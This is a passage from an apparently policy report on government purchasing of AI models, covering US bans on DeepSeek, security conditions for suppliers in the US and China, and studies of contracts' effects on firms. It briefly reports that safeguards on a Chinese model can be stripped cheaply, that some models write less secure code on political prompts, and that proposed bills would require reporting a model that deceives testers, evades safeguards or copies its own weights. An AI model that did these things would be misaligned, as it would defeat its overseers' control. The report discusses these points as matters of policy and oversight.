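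A buyer may not be able to tell easily where a model came from. If it receives the weights, an engineer can compare them with those of known models, because light retraining usually leaves most of the structure recognizable. If it gets only online access, it mostly has to trust the seller. Payment records don't help much. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

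The law firm Freshfields compares the defense act's restrictions with the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment in the Pentagon's supply chain. A contractor looking for Huawei equipment can read the label on a router, but to find out whether a programming assistant uses a banned model, it may have to ask the software's seller, who may have to ask the company that supplied the model.

The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product, and a standard for recording a model's origin. If an entry were false, the government would at least have a clear statement to hold the seller to. These measures would do more to enforce a ban than adding companies to a list, because a longer list is little use to an official who doesn't know a product contains a listed model.

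### Effects on developers

The American bans cost DeepSeek almost nothing in direct sales because it had no known federal contracts of any size. G in the bargaining condition was therefore close to zero.

DeepSeek could also lose users the bans don't cover (S). Suppose an American software company earns $10 million a year from a document-search tool that runs on DeepSeek, including $1 million from federal agencies. Changing to another model would cost $300,000 once, while maintaining a separate government version would cost $200,000 every year. The company would do better to replace DeepSeek for everyone, including the customers outside the bans who account for nine-tenths of its sales.

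But such spillovers do not seem to have slowed the use of Chinese models much. Bot Mutiny notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository in the year before the House report. DoorDash had authorized 25 Chinese model families and put them into substantial use. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. These figures are only rough evidence, because a download may lead to no real use and many of the downloads came before the DHS order became public.

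Allies also restricted DeepSeek, and they did so before Washington's broad bans. Taiwan, Australia and South Korea limited its use in government in February 2025, ten months before Congress passed the defense act. They had seen the same privacy policy and security research, which is a simpler explanation than American pressure.

The bans give DeepSeek little reason to change its models, because they set no standard of conduct that would make it eligible again. DHS's main objection is that the company and its servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to private companies' systems. DeepSeek could not change that by fixing the security flaws in its iPhone app or training its models to refuse more dangerous requests. The No Adversarial AI Act would remove a developer from the list only if it showed that its AI was not from one of the four countries.

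The bans give American developers some protection from competition, which matters most for open-weight models. The top American open-weight model placed tenth in an independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. An agency that wants to run a model on its own servers may now have to choose a weaker one. The bans matter less to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were already selling to agencies at very low prices.

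Chinese developers get more protection at home because American services are unavailable throughout China, not only in government offices. It is hard to say how much of Zhipu's or Alibaba's growth this explains.

### Security and protectionism

The best reason to ban DeepSeek's app and online service is that they send users' prompts to China. An official who pastes in a draft sanctions list gives it to a company that Chinese authorities can compel to hand over data. DHS also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. Agencies have plenty of other chatbots, so they lose little by avoiding DeepSeek's.

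That argument is much weaker for a model that runs on American servers. The House committees accepted that users' data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts the model domestically. The remaining risk is that the model itself behaves badly. DHS raises this as a possibility rather than a finding, saying that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

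Independent researchers cited by the House committees found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is the strongest public evidence of a problem in the weights themselves. A programmer might never notice such a flaw, and running the model on US servers would not remove it. But the result doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could have accidentally made it worse at related requests.

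Some of the committees' other evidence is about dangers that a purchasing ban can't reduce, because criminals can download the Chinese models regardless of what American agencies buy. The committees report that someone could strip most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

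The chairmen's comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because software is usually easier to replace than radio towers, provided the buyer knows which model it is using. Small American phone companies bought Huawei's cheap equipment despite a warning from Congress in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. DoorDash said replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

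China's commerce ministry called the DHS order discriminatory and accused Washington of using security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). Some evidence supports these claims. The bans depend on who made a model and don't require the government to find a fault in it, and the House committees combined their proposed ban with a plan to build an American open-weight alternative.

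The current bans are narrow, which is evidence against protectionism as the main motive. A government trying to protect its own industry would probably not ban only DeepSeek and leave agencies free to use Alibaba's Qwen. But the narrow scope is also hard to explain by security concerns, since the Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company and Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. DeepSeek's fame and the wish to avoid a wider quarrel with Beijing are probably better explanations than either motive.

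The same ministry said that China would take "all necessary measures" if the American restrictions caused it substantive harm. China could do little through government purchasing, where American models are already absent, but it has more power over the supply of Chinese models. In October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, as Chan reported. If the restrictions cover open weights, American companies could lose access to future Chinese models without any action by Washington, although they could keep running the copies they already have.

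## Security and safety conditions for selling to the state

The American bans on Chinese models depend on where a developer is based. Eligible suppliers must also meet conditions on how they work, most of which protect the government's data. Neither country seems to require developers to protect their model weights from theft in order to sell to the state, though a US law from December 2025 orders the Pentagon to write such a requirement.

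### What American agencies require

To sell a cloud service to a civilian agency, a developer normally needs authorization under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which the GSA runs. The service has to meet a low, moderate or high standard, depending on how much harm a breach would do. The moderate standard has more than 300 requirements on matters such as encryption and staff access. Under the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the service, an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the developer keeps reporting weaknesses afterward. A newer process relies more on automated evidence. In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chat services.

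A developer can avoid much of this work by selling through a cloud company that already has authorization. In 2025, for example, Amazon gained approval to offer some Claude models in its government cloud at the high standard.

The Pentagon adds its own impact levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers data classified as secret. Each higher level requires more isolation. At level 5 the provider must keep the service separate from its commercial customers, and at level 6 its administrators need security clearances.

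For classified work, the company itself also needs a clearance. An agency or an already cleared company usually has to sponsor the application, and the government then examines the applicant's owners and senior managers. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and smaller companies may not be able to wait that long. The Pentagon's innovation unit is planning a contract that would speed up clearances for startups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The National Law Review reports that the Pentagon has also proposed checking foreign ownership at companies that do no classified work but have defense contracts worth more than $5 million.

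Contractors that keep sensitive unclassified data on their own systems must follow the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose second level has 110 requirements. The Pentagon had planned to make outside assessments mandatory but suspended that phase, so contractors mostly assess themselves, according to the consultancy Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon suspended it partly because companies had trouble meeting the existing standard.

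### Model weights and training systems

Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and runs a copy for federal agencies from an authorized cloud in Virginia. If thieves break into the Texas site and copy the weights, they have the model that the agencies use. But the developer may not have broken any FedRAMP rule, because no federal data has leaked and the Virginia service is unharmed.

The same problem exists on military networks. A level 6 network protects its copy of the weights very well, but a thief can look for a less protected copy of the same model, or of a closely related one, on the developer's commercial servers.

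Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 could close part of this gap. It directs the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must address theft, tampering, poisoned training data and insider threats. It covers a system's weights, source code, training data and development methods. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, such as the military's classified networks.

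That would be a major change, but the law has limits. It covers AI that the Pentagon has acquired, so it might not cover a developer's most capable unreleased model. It applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, and a developer that sells only through an integrator may not have one. The list of protected components doesn't include the computers used for training. The Pentagon could still cover them, because the law calls for physical security and applies to companies that develop AI as well as those that host it.

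The law requires the Pentagon to amend its regular purchasing rules "or take other similar action". Those rules don't automatically apply to other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards to the four frontier developers, so officials would have to write the requirements into such agreements separately.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework and required only a progress report by June 16, 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a framework. The law also requires the Pentagon to build on CMMC, which is still changing. In September, officials were still reviewing contractors' comments on how to reform that program (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026).

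A neighboring provision, Section 1512, requires a security policy for the AI systems the Pentagon uses. The Congressional Research Service lists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and unauthorized access among the risks the policy must address. The Pentagon had to give Congress a review of that policy by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, but no public version seems to have appeared.

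Developers have their own reasons to protect weights, which are among their most valuable assets. Anthropic tightened its protection in May 2025 under its own safety policy, seven months before Congress passed Section 1513.

### What China requires

China's graded protection scheme for cybersecurity applies to almost anyone who operates a network in the country, whether or not they sell to the state. Operators grade each system from one to five, according to how much harm an attack on it would do to individuals, society or national security. They must register systems at grade two and above with the police, and a licensed assessor tests grade three systems every year. Public buyers often ask for proof of a grade when they buy cloud services.

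Because the scheme covers networks in general, it should also apply to the computers developers use to train models. It may therefore give Chinese training systems more baseline protection than any American purchasing condition does. But that protection comes from regulation rather than procurement, and the scheme's general controls were not written to stop a state-backed team from stealing a model. Theft is also a smaller concern for developers that publish their weights, though it still matters for models they keep private.

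A technical standard from February 2024, followed by a national version in November 2025, explains how to test answers for the security assessment that public chatbots may need. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also keeps a set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

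In China, companies that build systems for state secrets need a secrecy qualification. It has two grades, and only the higher one permits top secret work. The rules restrict foreign investment in these companies and require staff who handle secrets to be Chinese citizens. An integrator such as Shanxi 100 Trust can meet these conditions and install DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek itself needing the qualification.

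| Condition | What it mainly protects | Effect on the developer's model weights |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Agency data in cloud services | Protects a copy inside the authorized service |
| Pentagon impact levels | Military data | Isolates the copy on a military network |
| American clearances | Classified information | Vets staff on classified work, not every researcher |
| CMMC | Sensitive data on contractors' systems | Little, unless the weights are on the same systems |
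| Section 1513 | AI that the Pentagon acquires | Would require protection, but no framework is public |
| China's graded protection | Networks and the data on them | Indirect, but should include training systems |
| China's AI registration and testing | The public and the state, from prohibited content | None |
| China's secrecy qualifications | State secrets | None outside the systems used for secret work |

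China's Xinchuang lists add conditions for hardware and basic software.

### Political content and catastrophic misuse

China's content test sets conditions on model behavior, and officials can enforce them by refusing registration. The test covers 31 risks, beginning with content that could undermine the state, harm national unity or damage the country's image. It also covers discrimination, privacy violations and commercial wrongdoing, as well as terrorism and violence, which ordinary safety work elsewhere also addresses.

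Passing the test is little evidence that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse. A model could refuse every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and still help a user grow a dangerous pathogen. The February 2024 standard tells developers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers, whereas it sets precise thresholds for prohibited content. A government framework from September 2025 discusses similar risks in more detail, but it is voluntary.

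Open weights weaken both kinds of control, because the developer's test results don't apply to a copy that someone has retrained to refuse less.

### Models made for government

Anthropic's Claude Gov is the clearest example of a developer changing a model's behavior for government customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models built from those customers' feedback that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and have better knowledge of intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a source familiar with the models who said they can run in top secret environments.

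An ordinary version of Claude might decline to summarize a document marked secret because it looks like a leak. That refusal makes sense when the user is a member of the public, but not when the user is an intelligence analyst with a clearance. Reducing such refusals for cleared analysts corrects a mistake about who is asking, and it need not make the model more likely to help someone make a nerve agent.

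The change also meets most of the conditions for convincing evidence of influence, since it followed customers' requests, matched them, and did not affect the public models. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have given up a limit it had been defending. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement gives no results, so outsiders can't tell whether the model also refuses less often on more dangerous subjects.

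Some government products use a developer's existing models. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, for example, mainly let agencies run the company's existing models in their own Microsoft cloud. The Pentagon later asked OpenAI to supply a model with "minimal refusal rates". This request went further than anything Anthropic described, because it was not limited to classified documents.

### Tests, incident reports and outside evaluation

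No published contract in either country seems to require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, before it can sell. None seems to require an outside evaluation of those capabilities either. Most of the military contracts are secret, so some may contain such terms. In civilian purchasing, the GSA's clause gives agencies a right to test and to be told when safeguards are weakened, but it doesn't require a dangerous-capability test.

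Section 1533 of the defense act orders the Pentagon to assess AI models. A team of officials must write a common framework covering performance, security, testing and ethical principles. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), published by the legal research group LawAI. A major system has at least 500 users a year within the department, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. A powerful model used by 40 cyber specialists could therefore fall outside the mandatory assessment, even though it might be more dangerous than a chatbot with a million users.

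The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the obvious agency to run dangerous-capability tests. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It studies risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release under voluntary agreements from August 2024.

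Those agreements are separate from purchasing. A developer doesn't seem to need a CAISI result to win a federal contract, and a bad result doesn't automatically disqualify it. CAISI can still affect what agencies buy by publishing its findings. In 2025, for example, it reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

The tests that China's October 2025 guidance recommends to government departments don't include checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

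Incident reporting has similar gaps. FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules require suppliers to report breaches that affect government data, but they don't require a report when a model deceives its testers in a company laboratory without causing such a breach. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, a June 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents. California requires large developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, whether or not they sell to any government.

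### Proposals to buy safer AI

Several members of Congress want to use Pentagon contracts to fill these gaps. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed plan in June 2026. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a theft of model weights, including an attempt by a model to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. They would have seven days to report other alarming behavior or capabilities, such as deception, evading safeguards, or a new ability to help with biological weapons.

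The reporting clause would apply to any frontier model the contractor develops, not only those it sells to the Pentagon, so it would cover the unreleased models that Section 1513 may miss. The Pentagon would have to add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days. But the defense secretary would decide which models count as "frontier", so a secretary who didn't want the reports could designate very few.

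In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a narrower bill for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that these companies would have to disclose who can access their weights and training, any past thefts, and any unprompted actions by their models. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. Which companies are covered may depend on how the Pentagon measures a deal's value. The 2025 awards to the four frontier developers would meet the threshold if measured by their $200 million ceilings, but not if measured by the $2 million the Pentagon first committed to each.

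Other proposals are milder. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Ronny Jackson, is unusual in mentioning training infrastructure. It would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff and detecting spies, but explicitly makes the advice optional. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.

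The Senate Armed Services Committee included testing standards for military AI and a central store of incident reports in its defense bill for fiscal 2027. A House draft has its own reporting program. None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026.

Supporters can argue that setting conditions on government purchases is faster and easier to pass than regulating the whole industry. Crowell & Moring expects Section 1513 to help set security standards for AI in the general market too, because the Pentagon buys so much. A developer that secures a model's weights for the Pentagon would also protect the model its other customers use, since it is often the same one.

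### Objections

The government's share of revenue is too small to pay for expensive safety work. Suppose strict protection of weights and training systems costs a developer $300 million a year, and the Pentagon pays the developer $50 million a year. Under the bargaining condition G + S > C, the developer would refuse unless it also stood to lose more than $250 million of other business. The same contract would easily cover a reporting duty that cost $3 million a year. Small contracts can therefore support demands for information much better than demands for costly security. They can also support costly security that a developer was already planning, though the government would then deserve less credit for it.

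Enforcement is also weak and slow. CMMC began with a law for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025, while OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Even then, the Pentagon halted the program's outside assessments. False statements can still be expensive. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* describes a steady run of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without meeting them. But prosecutors need a clear requirement to enforce, and it is much easier to prove that a company didn't encrypt a database than that it overlooked a "materially concerning" behavior.

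Reporting requirements could also make developers less willing to share information with the government. Under Gillibrand's bill, developers would send their first reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who wrote the risk memorandum against Anthropic. A developer might hesitate to tell him that its new model deceives people. The House draft would bar the Pentagon from punishing a contractor solely for a good-faith report. Wiley's lawyers consider this protection weaker than contractors may want, and expect some to become reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

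The most serious problem is that the buyer may want fewer limits. Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they could quickly use the most advanced models. Section 1513 itself directs the Pentagon to weigh any security requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives officials who value speed a legal reason to require little security.

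Pentagon officials care about some kinds of safety. In June, Michael said that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). This is consistent with his demands on Anthropic, because he wanted to stop adversaries from misusing a model without letting its developer restrict the military. Purchasing conditions are therefore more likely to improve protection against theft than to preserve limits on what the government itself may do.

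### OpenAI's outside assessors

One of the larger safety changes of 2026 came without any known demand from a government buyer. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its work from inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and can publish its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

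No published federal contract gives an outside evaluator this kind of access. OpenAI's motives are harder to establish. It may have been responding partly to competition from Anthropic, which had given METR staff similar access a month earlier, and partly to lawsuits and the prospect of regulation. The arrangement is voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably narrow it or let it lapse.

A purchasing condition could make outside assessors' access harder to withdraw. The Pentagon could require any developer with a large AI contract to admit an independent assessor and share the findings before deployment. This would add little burden for a developer that already has assessors, so even a modest contract might be enough to get it to agree. Gillibrand's June bill doesn't require an outside assessor, and her bill with Banks doesn't appear to either.

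## Measured effects of government contracts on what firms develop

One company's history rarely shows what it would have done without a government contract, so economists compare many firms that won different contracts, or firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Their best evidence on AI comes from Chinese facial-recognition companies, whose products depend on state data far more than language models do.

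### Police data and facial recognition in China

Facial recognition requires huge numbers of face images, which Chinese police have. A company that builds a system for a police department usually gets to work with that department's video. A 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province, for example, called for a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether this access also helps companies develop products for private customers.

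Government contracts could increase or reduce the commercial software a firm develops. An algorithm that tracks a suspect from one street camera to the next can also track a shopper through a store, so police work may lead to a commercial product. But engineers who are busy with a police system can't write software for shops at the same time.

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each company's new software in a government register, then trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. They couldn't observe how much data a contract supplied, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras local government units had bought per resident. They classified a police contract as data-rich if the area had above-median camera coverage at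 the time, and data-scarce otherwise.

The first police contract was data-rich for 387 companies and data-scarce for 532. Comparing these two groups is more informative than comparing police contractors with other companies, because police probably choose better companies. Both groups got money, contacts and an official endorsement, but the data-rich group got much more data. The economists also compared each company with itself before the contract, which removes any fixed difference in quality between companies.

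| Additional products three years after the first police contract | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The main result is the difference between the groups. Richer data led companies to release about 1.9 more commercial products over three years, equal to 20% of what they had released before the contract, and 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%. Police work therefore didn't crowd out commercial development, but the extra data shifted companies' output toward government products.

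Data-rich contracts might have had other advantages, such as higher prices or wealthier local customers. Adjusting for the contract's value, the area's income and the type of work hardly changed the estimate. The effect also remained when the economists excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be most valuable, and contracts from a company's home province. To test whether data-rich contracts helped only by impressing other buyers, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won government work through another subsidiary. These subsidiaries had less to gain from a government endorsement, but rich data still helped them.

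So money doesn't explain the extra 1.9 commercial products. But it could still matter more than data overall. Companies with data-scarce contracts released 5.8 more commercial products, three times the extra gain from rich data, and money, reputation or experience could have caused much of that increase. Some of it might have happened without a contract, since growing companies are more likely to win one.

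Part of the benefit of rich data could come from learning to handle large datasets. Companies with data-rich contracts did release more software for storing and managing data. But adjusting for how much of this software they had made beforehand barely changed the result, so the data itself, or the algorithms trained on it, probably had a direct effect.

The study has several weaknesses. Camera coverage is a rough proxy for the data a company received. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly about 72% of the time. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality or profits, although the result was similar for major releases alone. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and after 18 months the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero.

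### Unrest, surveillance purchases and new software

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined why police bought the technology, combining the company data with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

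Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could cause both unrest and purchases. The economists therefore also used weather to predict unrest, since a thunderstorm may affect whether people protest but is unlikely to change police budgets directly. This gave an even larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38. The purchases seem to have helped curb unrest, because weather that usually encourages it had less effect where police had already bought more of the technology.

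A company whose first police contract followed local unrest released about 10 more products over the next two years. About five were commercial and three or four were for government, including more surveillance software. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to showing that a state's particular needs changed what AI companies built.

The evidence on commercial software is weaker than these totals imply. The police contractors released 5.5 more commercial products than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places, such as schools and hospitals. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the difference to 2.0, which was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant, at 1.6, when the economists used weather to predict the unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that adjusting for contract value overcorrects, because money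 is one of the ways a contract helps a company. That is reasonable, but it means that money may explain much more of this result than of the earlier one about data.

Companies with police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other public contracts. This estimate relies on few cases because the economists found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies.

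The researchers found no sign that the contracts led companies without them to develop less software, but they couldn't tell whether the boom in facial recognition took money or engineers away from other kinds of AI. *AI-tocracy* uses the same companies and software register as the earlier study, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's result.

### Open and specified competitions at the US Air Force

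The Air Force gives small companies research contracts through the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force describes, sometimes in great detail, the product it wants, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force might need.

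*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available budget determined the lowest winning score. Companies just above and just below that score should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

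Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the SBIR program by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by about 9. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It made another SBIR award more likely, but that result was only weakly significant. Award size can't explain why open competitions did better, because an initial open award was worth about $50,000 and a conventional one $150,000.

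Open competitions also attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, and these might have done better anyway. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. For these companies, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional competitions with looser descriptions also led to more patents than those with strict ones. The freedom to propose an idea therefore seems to matter in itself, probably because companies can offer something the Air Force didn't know to ask for.

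The estimates have wide margins of error, and the companies had only a few years to show results. One author worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success, though the method leaves limited room for bias. The awards also paid for early research that might lead to sales later, unlike an agency's purchase of a finished product.

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier developers described the work so broadly that they resemble the open competitions. If the Air Force results apply to them, such agreements are useful for discovering what a developer's technology can do for the military, but much less useful for getting a developer to build something it doesn't already want to.

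### Defense research spending and private research

Government funding could also change how much companies spend on their own research. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) examined this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* with data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Governments may fund research in industries that are already growing, so the economists used predicted changes in defense research budgets to isolate the effect of the funding.

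In the 2019 version of the study, Moretti and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research, which means public money increases private spending instead of replacing it. Suppose companies in an industry spend $1 billion of their own money on research and the government spends $200 million. If the government spent another $20 million, the companies would spend an extra $50–60 million.

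This evidence concerns research funding more than procurement. A ministry that buys chatbot subscriptions isn't paying for research, although the developer may spend some of the income on it. The estimate also covers total private research, so it can't show whether companies moved from civilian to military projects. China isn't an OECD member, so its companies may respond differently.

The percentages also become meaningless when government funding is tiny. The Pentagon initially committed $2 million to OpenAI's prototype agreement. If that were OpenAI's only government research money, the formula would implausibly predict that doubling it would lead the company to increase its own research spending by more than half, or billions of dollars.

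### Applying the results to language models

None of these studies covers the development of large language models, and the contracts in the Chinese and Air Force studies date from 2019 or earlier. Several differences suggest that government contracts influence the priorities of the leading American developers less than those of the companies studied.

The companies in the Air Force study had about 20 employees on average. A small award can take up much of such a company's time and help it convince its first investors. OpenAI already has investors and customers, and a small award would pay for very little of its work. The Chinese sample is more varied, since it includes the camera maker Hikvision and parts of Baidu, but most of the companies in it were also far smaller than today's frontier developers. In 2024, Zhipu was small enough for one large contract to affect its plans, but it has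 since grown quickly.

Dependence on state data probably matters even more. Facial-recognition companies have no close substitute for police video from thousands of streets, but language-model developers can learn from websites, books, code and their own users. Under the GSA's clause, American civilian agencies also forbid developers to train on government data. When a Chinese city runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, DeepSeek doesn't get the city's data, so the main mechanism in the facial-recognition study, access to government data, is absent.

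Hospitals, courts and intelligence agencies, however, hold records that developers can't find online. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government health data could have effects similar to those of police video. A company like iFlytek, which supplies Chinese hospitals and courts, might benefit if its contracts give it access to such records. Feedback can also help developers who receive no records. Anthropic, for example, used comments from national security customers to develop Claude Gov.

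The largest American developers differ from the companies in these studies in their reliance on government sales as well as in size. They depend on government customers far less than SenseTime did in 2021. Integrators that sell mainly to the state, such as the suppliers of the PLA's DeepSeek-based tools, are much more like the companies studied.

Another difference could make government more influential than the studies imply. A language model is more general than a facial-recognition system, so an improvement made for one agency can reach every customer through the next release. If the Pentagon paid a developer to make a model run more cheaply, banks and schools could benefit too. That would strengthen the kind of commercial spillover found in China.

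The studies also measure only what companies gain from a contract, so they provide little evidence about threats to a company's other business (S in the bargaining condition). Such threats were the main source of the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic.

The results are also much less informative about security and safety than about priorities. Counts of software and patents show how much a company develops and, in the Chinese studies, for whom. They don't measure whether the company protected its systems better or removed a limit on how customers could use its products. The data would look the same if a police contractor that released eight more products had also weakened its privacy rules for all of them.

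Repeating this research on frontier developers would be difficult because there are so few. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements treated four of the leading American developers almost identically, which left hardly any others to compare them with. Chinese local governments offer a better opportunity because they bought AI systems at different times and on different terms. Researchers could compare what integrators developed after narrowly winning or narrowly losing a city's tender. But this would measure the effect on companies that install AI models, and many of them don't train their own.
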